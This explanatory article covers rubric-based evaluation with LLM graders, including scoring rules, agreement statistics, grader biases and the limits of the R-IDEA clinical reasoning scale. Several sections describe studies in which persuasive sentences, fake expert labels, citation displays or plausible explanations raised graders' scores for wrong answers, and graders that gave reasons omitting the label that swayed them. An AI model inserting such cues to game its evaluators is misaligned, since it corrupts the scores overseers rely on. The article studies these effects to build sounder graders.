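| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar drug | −6 | Yes | No |

Answer A gives mostly good advice, then suggests ibuprofen if the paracetamol doesn't work. Answer B is less detailed but safe. Here are their scores under three scoring rules, with an empty answer for comparison.

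| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points over maximum positive points | 6/14 = 0.43 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 0/14 = 0 |
| Avoiding the fault earns six points | 12/20 = 0.60 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| No criterion about the fault | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 0/14 = 0 |

HealthBench uses the first rule, under which B wins. Without the negative criterion, the rubric would list only things a good answer should contain, and A would win easily even though its advice could put her in hospital.

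Even with the penalty, A would have tied with B if it had also suggested a heat pack, which would have earned it two more points.

The second rule treats avoiding a fault as something to reward, as the formula by Gunjal and colleagues in the first section does. It gives the same ranking as the first rule here, and it always will if both use the same rubric. Let $P$ be the total of the positive points, $N$ the total of the penalties and $s$ the score under the first rule. The score under the second rule is then

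$$s' = \frac{P\,s + N}{P + N}$$

which is $0.7s + 0.3$ in this case. Every answer gets 0.3 for doing no harm, including an answer with no words in it. (On the chest-pain rubric from the first section, an empty reply would score 0.23.)

The second rule also shrinks the gaps between answers, here by 30%, and by more on rubrics with heavier penalties. Prompts with the most serious possible faults will tend to have the most penalty points, so when a developer averages scores over thousands of prompts, differences on those prompts will count for less.

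The first rule can also hide errors when negative scores are raised to zero. Rao and Callison-Burch's software does this, so a reply that only recommended ibuprofen would get zero, the same as an empty reply. An evaluator who cares about the difference can keep the raw totals or flag critical errors separately, as Jiang and colleagues do.

The weights also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score. Suppose the grader overlooks the sentence about ibuprofen in answer A. It still judges four of the five criteria correctly, which is 80% accuracy, but A's score doubles to 0.86 and is now higher than B's.

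### How often graders match physicians

Inexpensive graders now achieve up to about 80% accuracy on HealthBench, measured against physicians' judgments of whether some of its replies meet the criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models from their vendors' cheaper tiers. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority view on 70.4% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. OpenAI had refined HealthBench's criteria to suit its own grader, so a newly written rubric might well be harder to apply.

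These percentages are raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. Raw agreement is easy to misread when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose physicians judge 90 of 100 criteria met and 10 unmet. One grader marks every criterion "met" without reading anything. Another correctly marks six of the ten unmet criteria as unmet, but wrongly marks six of the met criteria as unmet too. Both graders have 90% raw agreement with the physicians.

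| Measure | Always says "met" | Catches six of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Raw agreement can't distinguish between these graders, but the other measures can. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is how often the two graders would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept its own overall rate of "met" and "unmet". The second grader gives a verdict of "met" 88 times, so $p_e$ is $0.90 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.12$, or 0.804, and kappa is 0.49.

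Balanced accuracy averages the share of met criteria that the grader gets right with the share of unmet criteria that it gets right. Macro-F1 also accounts for false alarms, using the precision and recall of each verdict. For "unmet", precision is the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and recall is the share of the physicians' "unmet" verdicts that the grader finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, which for the second grader are 0.94 for "met" and 0.55 for "unmet". None of these measures uses the criteria's weights, so misjudging the ibuprofen criterion counts no more than misjudging the heat pack criterion.

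Correcting for chance makes a difference in practice. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade three AI research tools on 65 questions with 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 54%, so kappa was only 0.53.

Disagreement was highest on criteria that concern reasoning. The rate was 27.9% on criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% on criteria about listing things or going into depth. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, so the categories are rough. But if the pattern holds, an overall agreement figure will overstate agreement on the part of a rubric meant to capture expert reasoning.

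### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

Two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite advice about splitting up the grader's work. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that graders were much more accurate when they judged each criterion in a separate call than when they judged the whole list at once. The criteria were about following instructions, such as whether a reply keeps to a length limit or stays in a given role. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.17% with separate calls and 70.44% with a single call. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had 77.38% and 69.90%. Pan and colleagues suggest that a long list makes the grader more likely to overlook individual items.

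In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND recommend grading with a single model call that contains the whole rubric and returns one overall score. They tested five methods on school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers and the logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. They report that the single call reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

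That figure compares the single-call graders with weaker models that also used a single call, such as Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. It is evidence for using a better model, but it doesn't show whether splitting helps.

Dev and colleagues tested two ways of splitting the work. In one, which they call criteria decomposition, a model broke a general grading scale into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set the weights using synthetic answers. This did worse than the single call with every model they tried. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate calls, because the criteria and weights were also new, and models are often poor at writing criteria, as the previous section described.

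Dev and colleagues tried a method closer to Pan and colleagues' on two of the four collections. In this method, which they call "list of items", the grader judges each item in a separate call and a program adds up the results. On the biology answers, where experts had written between 1 and 22 items per question, separate calls did better than a single call for three of the five models. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved the most, with its average error falling from 26.3% of the scale to 15.5%. The two strongest models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did slightly worse with separate calls, but with only 48 answers those differences could be chance. On the agents' logs, the single call had a lower error for all five models.

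Both studies used GPT-4.1, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict. The difference in tasks may explain some of it, since following instructions naturally divides into independent requirements, while successfully ordering DNA is closer to a single achievement.

The metrics probably matter more. Pan and colleagues count correct verdicts, while Dev and colleagues measure how far the total is from the experts' total, which lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. On a list of ten equally weighted criteria, a grader that wrongly passes two and wrongly fails two gets only six verdicts right, but its total matches the experts'. A grader that makes one mistake gets nine verdicts right, but its total is off by one. The second grader therefore does better on Pan and colleagues' measure and worse on Dev and colleagues'.

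The way Pan and colleagues chose their test items also favours separate calls. They first had four models judge each whole checklist in one pass, and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then judged those criteria one at a time, and where they agreed, their verdict became the correct label for the easier part of the benchmark. For the harder part, two stronger models chose the label after reading the four models' reasons. When people checked a sample of 160 labels, they agreed with 85%. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the 12-point advantage that separate calls gave GPT-4.1 is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary rubric.

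A better reason for separate calls is that they make different graders' scores more similar. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same replies on another benchmark. When the graders judged the whole rubric at once without explaining their verdicts, GPT-5.1 gave the replies 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. With separate calls and an explanation before each verdict, the range narrowed to 62–74%. That range is still too wide for published scores from different graders to be comparable.

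Using a separate call for each criterion makes sense when someone will use the individual verdicts, for example to catch dangerous advice or to find out what a model does badly. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the number of requests rises in line with the number of criteria, but the cost rises far less. If only the total matters, neither study settles which method is better, and a developer would do best to try both on a sample that experts have already graded. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict seems worthwhile with either method, since it improved balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points in all of Pan and colleagues' comparisons.

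### Why agreement is not validity

Graders that agree with one another may all be wrong in the same way. In their comparison of graders, Rao and Callison-Burch used seven collections in which people had rated text on a scale. In all seven, the models agreed more with one another than with the people. On HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies, the average kappa was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

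Some of this may just be a difference in convention, since the models tended to give lower ratings than people did on six of the collections. But the models also made the same specific mistakes. When Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors were independent, only about half would have matched. Agreement among a panel of models is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

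Agreement with human ratings can also be misleading. LFQA is a collection of answers to questions that ordinary people ask, some written by ChatGPT and others by Reddit users. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a rule that uses only whether an answer came from ChatGPT or Reddit. It matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time, and none of the graders was significantly more or less accurate. A grader could reach the same figure by recognising ChatGPT's style, without judging the content. The next section covers other ways style can sway graders.

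Accurate grading also doesn't help much if the criteria are wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be difficult. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Graders that wrote their own criteria picked the better answer about 58% of the time, and using criteria written by people improved their accuracy by 27 percentage points. These graders could apply a good rubric reasonably well but struggled to decide what it should contain. A test that supplies the rubric and checks only the verdicts will miss this problem.

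### TASTE and the limits of expert agreement

For some work, even experts find it hard to say what the criteria should be. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where it may take years to see that a project was a good choice. The study used human researchers' preferences as the standard because nothing better was available.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. At first, their preferences between proposals matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion,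 the judgements they made with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A more detailed rubric might help with the weighing, but it can't resolve disagreements about which technique will work.

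The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, based on a comparison with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The estimate applies only to pairs that the filter kept, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers agree on proposals in general.

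The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. No other model did clearly better than chance. The models had seen the same rubric as the researchers. With 92 pairs, sampling error alone is about ten points in either direction, and the true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5's lead over chance is therefore slim, though its gap to 77% is harder to explain by luck.

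Two weaknesses help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they could test this on only 18 pairs.

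The comparison with 77% isn't quite fair, because the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements and the models had not. The researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, though on a harder set of pairs. Nobody has tested how models would do after a similar discussion.

A model may also score low because it has consistent preferences that differ from those of these ten researchers, and agreement with them can't show whose preferences are better. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring judgements about experiments against their actual results, and the best model beat the human experts. The two findings are compatible because predicting an experiment's result is a different task from deciding which safety project is worth doing. But a developer who saw only the TASTE result might conclude that models lack research judgement altogether.

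## When sounding expert raises the score

A language model can imitate the way experts write even when it gets the substance wrong. To test whether this misleads graders, researchers have them score answers that are equally good but look different, or answers where the more impressive-looking one is worse. Model graders often favor the more impressive-looking answer, though the size of the effect varies a lot with the grader and with what makes the answer look impressive.

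### AI-written sections against the experts' originals

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study Meta announced in September 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from each of a set of published computer-science papers. They gave a model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing section at about the original length. A grader then chose between the new section and the original, seeing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and graders. The grader preferred the AI-written section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which graded.

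A standard rubric made the preference stronger. GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and under those rubrics the AI-written section scored higher every time. Li and colleagues found that such rubrics mostly list claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A model that summarizes the whole paper in its introduction meets many of these criteria, while an author who deliberately left the details for later loses marks.

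These results show a bias only if the originals were better, which the researchers assumed but didn't test. That assumption isn't always safe. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI-written reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases, as did an AI grader. The stronger evidence of a problem in Meta's study is that the rubrics rewarded introductions that repeat the whole paper, which few readers want.

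To fix this, Meta revises the rubrics until the experts' text scores higher. One model writes its own version of each expert passage. A second model receives the current instructions for writing rubrics, the average gap between the human and AI scores, and the cases where the AI text scored higher. It then revises the instructions to widen the gap in the humans' favour, and the cycle repeats. On five papers held back from the revisions, the AI text led by an average of 4.2 points before the revisions, and the human text led by 2.76 afterward. The revised rubrics gave more credit for concise writing and for choosing what belongs in the section.

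A model with this goal might learn to detect AI writing. Li and colleagues told it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and checked the result on papers of different quality. The human text outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers but only 0.37 for low-quality ones. This suggests that the rubrics partly measure quality, though they may also detect authorship. The rubrics also need a capable grader. When the researchers applied the method to stories and Wikipedia articles, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored the AI text higher even with the revised rubrics.

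Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on scores from the revised rubrics. The human evaluation consisted of 38 blind judgements by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. The margins are large, but they are between two versions of one model, and the researchers report no human comparison with the experts' originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) noted at the time of the announcement that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

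### Persuasive phrases and expert labels

Meta's AI-written sections differed from the originals in substance as well as style. Other experiments isolate a cue by adding it to an otherwise identical answer.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. They then inserted sentences that used one of seven persuasion techniques, such as claiming that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, praising the grader's expertise, or claiming that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

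The appeal to the grader's past decisions worked best. In a breakdown for four of the graders, it raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and benchmark, with a mean increase of 3.55% across those 22. The largest increase from any one technique was 8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 graders are vulnerable, but averages like the 3.55% leave out the cases where persuasion lowered scores. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and over all 42 they fell by about 0.7% on average. Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with a solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, and claiming an expert's approval lowered them on five. It may be more worrying that GPT-4o scored the wrong solutions at about 3 out of 5 even without persuasion, although some of that may be fair partial credit.

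The researchers tried two defences on Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling the grader to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the inflation worse, because it included the persuasive claims in its justification. Pan and colleagues found that explaining first made graders more accurate on ordinary answers, so the advice to explain first may need an exception where people have a motive to manipulate the grader. All 14 models are now old, and the newest, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025.

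A claim of expertise can also come from outside the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions. They told it that a human expert in the field had written one answer and that the other came from an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label, and 44% of the time when the second answer had it. At least 18 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the label.

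When choosing between two short stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first 83% of the time when it was labeled human-written and the second AI-written, and 61% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance because there were so few pairs, such as the 7-point advantage GPT-4o gave the "human" label over "unknown" on the Reddit answers. The researchers tested the expert label only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

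Both graders had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities like clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels, so someone checking their explanations would have seen nothing wrong.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

Evaluators can strip out flattery and labels, but a rubric for expert reasoning requires the grader to read the answer's explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an explanation affects a grader's verdict on the answer itself. GPT-5.4 mini wrote answers and explanations for 180 questions about images, including medical scans and charts, and 96 of the answers were wrong. Fourteen graders saw the image but no reference answer, and judged each answer with and without an explanation. These are the average results.

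| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The graders became more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from discernment using signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements:

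$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right]$$

Here $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers the grader rejects, $R_c$ is the share of correct answers it rejects, and $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the grader is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a higher $c$ means it is stricter. Explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while $d'$ didn't clearly change.

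Accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points from 58.3%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, which is why the researchers recommend reporting results for correct and incorrect answers separately.

The graders responded to the content of the explanations. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Rhetoric added little. Across the 41 techniques used in the persuasive arguments, how rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked. Even on easy questions, which the graders themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of planted wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

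The eight open models, which are fairly small, were the easiest to sway. Their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, compared with 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though Luna was more lenient on a second set of images. The commercial models are a generation behind the current ones, and the figures may not carry over to newer graders or to questions without images.

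Telling the graders to decide conservatively helped on average, and so did making them answer the question themselves first. But the conservative instruction raised one small model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point, so a developer would have to test it on the grader they use.

### Citations, and the cost of ignoring them

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that telling a grader to ignore presentation, the obvious fix, can also stop the grader from noticing real differences in quality.

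One experiment started with 200 pairs of answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one also displayed source titles, sentence numbers and blocks of evidence. The correct verdict was a tie, which graders were allowed to declare. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Extra length didn't explain the whole effect, and the display of sources seemed to matter most.

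Citations had far less influence when one answer was clearly better. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but only one had citations, and it omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer almost every time.

The researchers then made the instructions against citations progressively stricter. Under the strictest version, a deliberate stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and Claude 11%. They hardly ever chose the worse answer, but called nearly everything a tie. But a milder instruction to put correctness first had already reduced Claude's rate to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79%.

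A two-step protocol avoided most of the loss. In the first call, a model turns each answer into a plain record without the display of sources. The record keeps the conclusion, notes how complete and specific the supporting argument is, and lists any unsupported claims. In the second call, the grader compares the two records. With this protocol, the three graders chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time and never chose the worse one. It costs five to six times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first step may do part of the grading, because it records missing support explicitly.

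### What the wording of a criterion gives away

The rubric's wording can also predict the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of each HealthBench criterion, without showing it the answer. It did better than chance, even after they adjusted for one verdict being more common than the other. They found a similar pattern with rubrics for research questions.

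This alone doesn't show that the grader was ignoring the answers, because even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Some criteria are easier to meet than others. For example, most replies to a patient will recommend seeing a doctor, but few will give the exact starting dose of a drug.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether verdicts changed when they should. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one reply meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The grader's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of these pairs. In a second test, they kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped 16.8% of the time for replies by one model and 32.2% for replies by another.

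The second test is less convincing because a reply can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a reply that never mentions blood thinners neither recommends them nor advises against them. In addition, the grader, Qwen2.5-7B, was a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the test material. Some of the unexpected verdicts may be due to bad test replies, and a stronger grader might well do better.

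### When a grader should trust a cue

Some cues have no bearing on the quality of an answer, so evaluators can remove them before grading. Praising the grader doesn't make a proof more correct, and neither does a label naming the author. In the experiments, researchers assigned these labels without regard to who wrote the text, so the labels carried no information. Even a true label describes the writer rather than the answer being graded.

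Citations can be a reasonable sign of quality. A lawyer has good reason to prefer a memo whose sources are easy to check, provided that the sources exist and support the claims. A rubric criterion can give credit for that support, but the grader then needs to see the text of the sources as well as the list of references.

The hardest cues to handle are those that were fair signs of a sound answer until models learned to produce them. Suppose that 80% of sound answers and 20% of unsound ones come with a fluent, detailed explanation, and that half of all answers are sound. An answer with such an explanation is then sound 80% of the time. Now suppose models attach an equally fluent explanation to 95% of answers of both kinds. An answer with one is then sound only 50% of the time, so the explanation is no longer useful evidence.

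The results from Cai and colleagues fit this pattern, since explanations made graders more accepting without clearly making them better at spotting errors. Meta's first rubrics, which rewarded coverage, may be another example. A person who can mention every result in a paper probably understands much of it, but a model with the paper in its prompt can easily list them.

### Testing a grader with paired answers

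A developer can measure these effects with pairs of answers that differ only in style. The developer starts with answers that experts have already graded, including plenty of wrong ones, and makes a copy of each with one change, such as more technical vocabulary or a list of sources. A person checks that the copy makes no new substantive claims, and the grader then scores both versions using the real rubric.

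For instance, if the warfarin reply that suggested ibuprofen is edited to begin "As a consultant haematologist", it should still lose its six points. If the edit adds a list of sources and the rubric has a criterion about citing them, the verdict on that criterion may legitimately change, but the others should stay the same.

Suppose that the developer checks 200 verdicts, and that 18 change from unmet to met while 4 change the other way. The net effect and its approximate standard error are

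$$\frac{18 - 4}{200} = 7\%, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{18 + 4}}{200} \approx 2.3\%$$

so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The calculation treats the verdicts as independent. Several verdicts on one answer usually aren't, which makes the real uncertainty larger.) Correct and incorrect answers need separate totals, and a third copy padded with neutral text shows how much of the effect is due to length alone. When the grader compares two answers, the developer should also swap their order and any labels.

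If the test reveals a bias and the developer adds an instruction to counter it, the grader needs a second test on pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality, because the new instruction may have made it call everything a tie. It also helps to test the grader on replies written to meet each criterion and replies written to break it. If both get the same verdict, either the criterion is unclear or the grader can't apply it.

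To check how an explanation affects the score, the developer can have the grader judge the conclusion alone, ideally against a reference answer, and then again with the explanation visible. An expert can review the cases where the verdict changes, because a good explanation may have corrected the grader's mistake, or a merely plausible one may have misled the grader.

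## What a high reasoning score does and does not show

A high reasoning score from an accurate grader that ignores style shows that the answer meets the criteria, but people usually want to conclude more than that. Medicine is a good place to test whether they can, because researchers have scored both doctors and several generations of models with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for the reasoning that doctors write in patients' notes. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that AI researchers increasingly use R-IDEA to evaluate more than accuracy.

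### The four parts of R-IDEA

In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021) revised the 2015 IDEA tool by describing what earns each point. The rater reads the part of a hospital admission note where the doctor assesses the problem and sets out a plan.

| Part | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for the key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course and precise medical terms for the problem |
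| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | An explicit list of possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | At least two objective findings |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | At least two objective findings about at least one alternative |

All of these criteria check whether something is present in the note, and no point depends on the diagnosis being right. Schaye and colleagues didn't have the patients' full records when they developed the scale, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning without judging its accuracy. They intended a supervising doctor to assess both when using the scale in practice.

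An invented note about the man with chest pain describes a 58-year-old smoker with acute, severe chest pain that began an hour ago. It ranks a heart attack first, citing an abnormal heart tracing and a raised blood marker of heart damage. It ranks aortic dissection second, citing the pain in his back and the different blood pressures in his arms. This note would score 10. But a dissection can injure the heart and cause both abnormal results, so the leading diagnosis may be wrong. The note would still score 10 if it also recommended blood thinners.

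Trainee doctors often score much lower. Schaye and colleagues rated 252 notes by 30 trainees, and the average score was 5.75. The trainees did well on the summary (3.37 out of 4) but badly on explaining alternatives (0.49 out of 2). The researchers thought this was because trainees spent less time on the alternatives, not because explaining them is a separate skill. A language model will write out as many alternatives as requested, so part of its advantage on this scale may come from writing more.

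A score of 6 or more counts as high quality, and 53% of the trainees' notes scored that high. Four physicians set this cut-off by naming the lowest and highest cut-offs and failure rates they would accept, then combining these with the actual distribution of scores. The cut-off depends partly on how well those trainees scored and how many of them the physicians were willing to fail, so it has no obvious meaning when applied to a model.

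Agreement between raters was high, but Schaye and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few trainees to test how the note scores relate to other measures, such as how well the writers diagnose patients.

### From GPT-4 to a nearly perfect score

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with attending physicians, who are fully qualified, and residents, who are still training in a specialty. The 20 cases came from a teaching collection of virtual patients, and each had four stages, from the first presentation to the test results.

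| | Median score | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest median score but also made the fewest errors, which a reader could not tell from the median scores alone. About 11 of GPT-4's responses contained errors, compared with 10 of the attending physicians' and 2 of the residents', so GPT-4 and the attending physicians were effectively level. Longer explanations may give a writer more chances to say something false.

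A study published in *Science* in April 2026 tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a later model than GPT-4 (2023), on the same 20 cases. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses. In the earlier study, GPT-4 got 47 perfect scores, attending physicians 28 and residents 16, each out of 80 responses or slightly fewer. The prompt asked o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification. Those are essentially the parts of the scale, so a model can earn most of the 10 points by following instructions carefully.

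This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is so easy that nearly everyone taking it gets top marks. A model that reasoned far better than o1-preview could gain only two more perfect scores. Nearly all of o1-preview's responses have the same mark, so the scale also doesn't help find the weaker ones.

Nearly perfect reasoning scores didn't mean that o1-preview had named nearly every dangerous condition. For 18 of the same cases, physicians had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider when the patient first arrives. In the median case o1-preview named 92% of them, but in the worst quarter of cases it named 62% or fewer. It wasn't significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents, though with so few cases the study could have missed a real advantage.

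Brodeur and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives better evidence of diagnostic ability. They gave the full version of o1 and two attending physicians the written records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written each list of diagnoses, scored the lists against the patient's final diagnosis, established from the whole record. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the published version covers 76 patients. At the first assessment, when the records contained the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two attending physicians.

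Good layout alone can't bring these figures to 100%, but they still have limits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion from text, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing a patient. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* quotes the researchers' warning that existing benchmarks may overstate how well models handle the messy data of ordinary clinical work.

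OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so it was already 19 months old when *Science* published the study. The results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The problem with the scale still applies, though, because a stronger model makes a ceiling effect worse.

### Good explanations based on too little information

R-IDEA also doesn't score how well doctors gather the information they need before they write a note. The virtual cases supplied this information at each stage, whereas in Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues' *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the models had to ask for it.

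The team wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds: the first consultation, the early days in hospital, and the final classification and treatment plan. In each round, a model could request one item of information at a time, such as a biopsy result, or stop and commit to a diagnosis and treatment. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded the answers against reference answers written by specialists, and their grades agreed well with a blood-cancer specialist's.

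The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the mean was 56.3%. The researchers also used an adapted R-IDEA to grade the reasoning traces of the 17 models that showed them in full. Yet those traces averaged 8.22 out of 10, and 91% of them reached 6, the cut-off used for trainees.

The models' requests for information help explain the difference. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they often didn't request the genetic results that determine treatment. Most models' reasoning scores rose slightly in that round, even though accuracy fell. A model can write a careful, well-supported argument from the evidence it has without having ordered a test it needed.

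Across the 17 models, reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.56 with accuracy, so models with better-scoring traces tended to be more accurate. The abstract overstates the result when it calls the two "decorrelated". Across all 32 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of available information a model obtained. Nobody tested whether the difference between these correlations is more than chance. A generally capable model may also do better at everything.

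The size of the gap between reasoning scores and accuracy is also uncertain for other reasons. Many of the lost marks were for imprecision. In the third round, 41.6% of diagnoses were fully correct and 11.6% were wrong, while the rest named the right kind of disease without the full subtype. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the traces, and two of the three highest-scoring models were also Anthropic's, so it may have favoured writing like its own. One researcher checked a sample of 50 of its gradings. Whatever the size of the gap, a score for the written argument can leave out evidence the model never requested.

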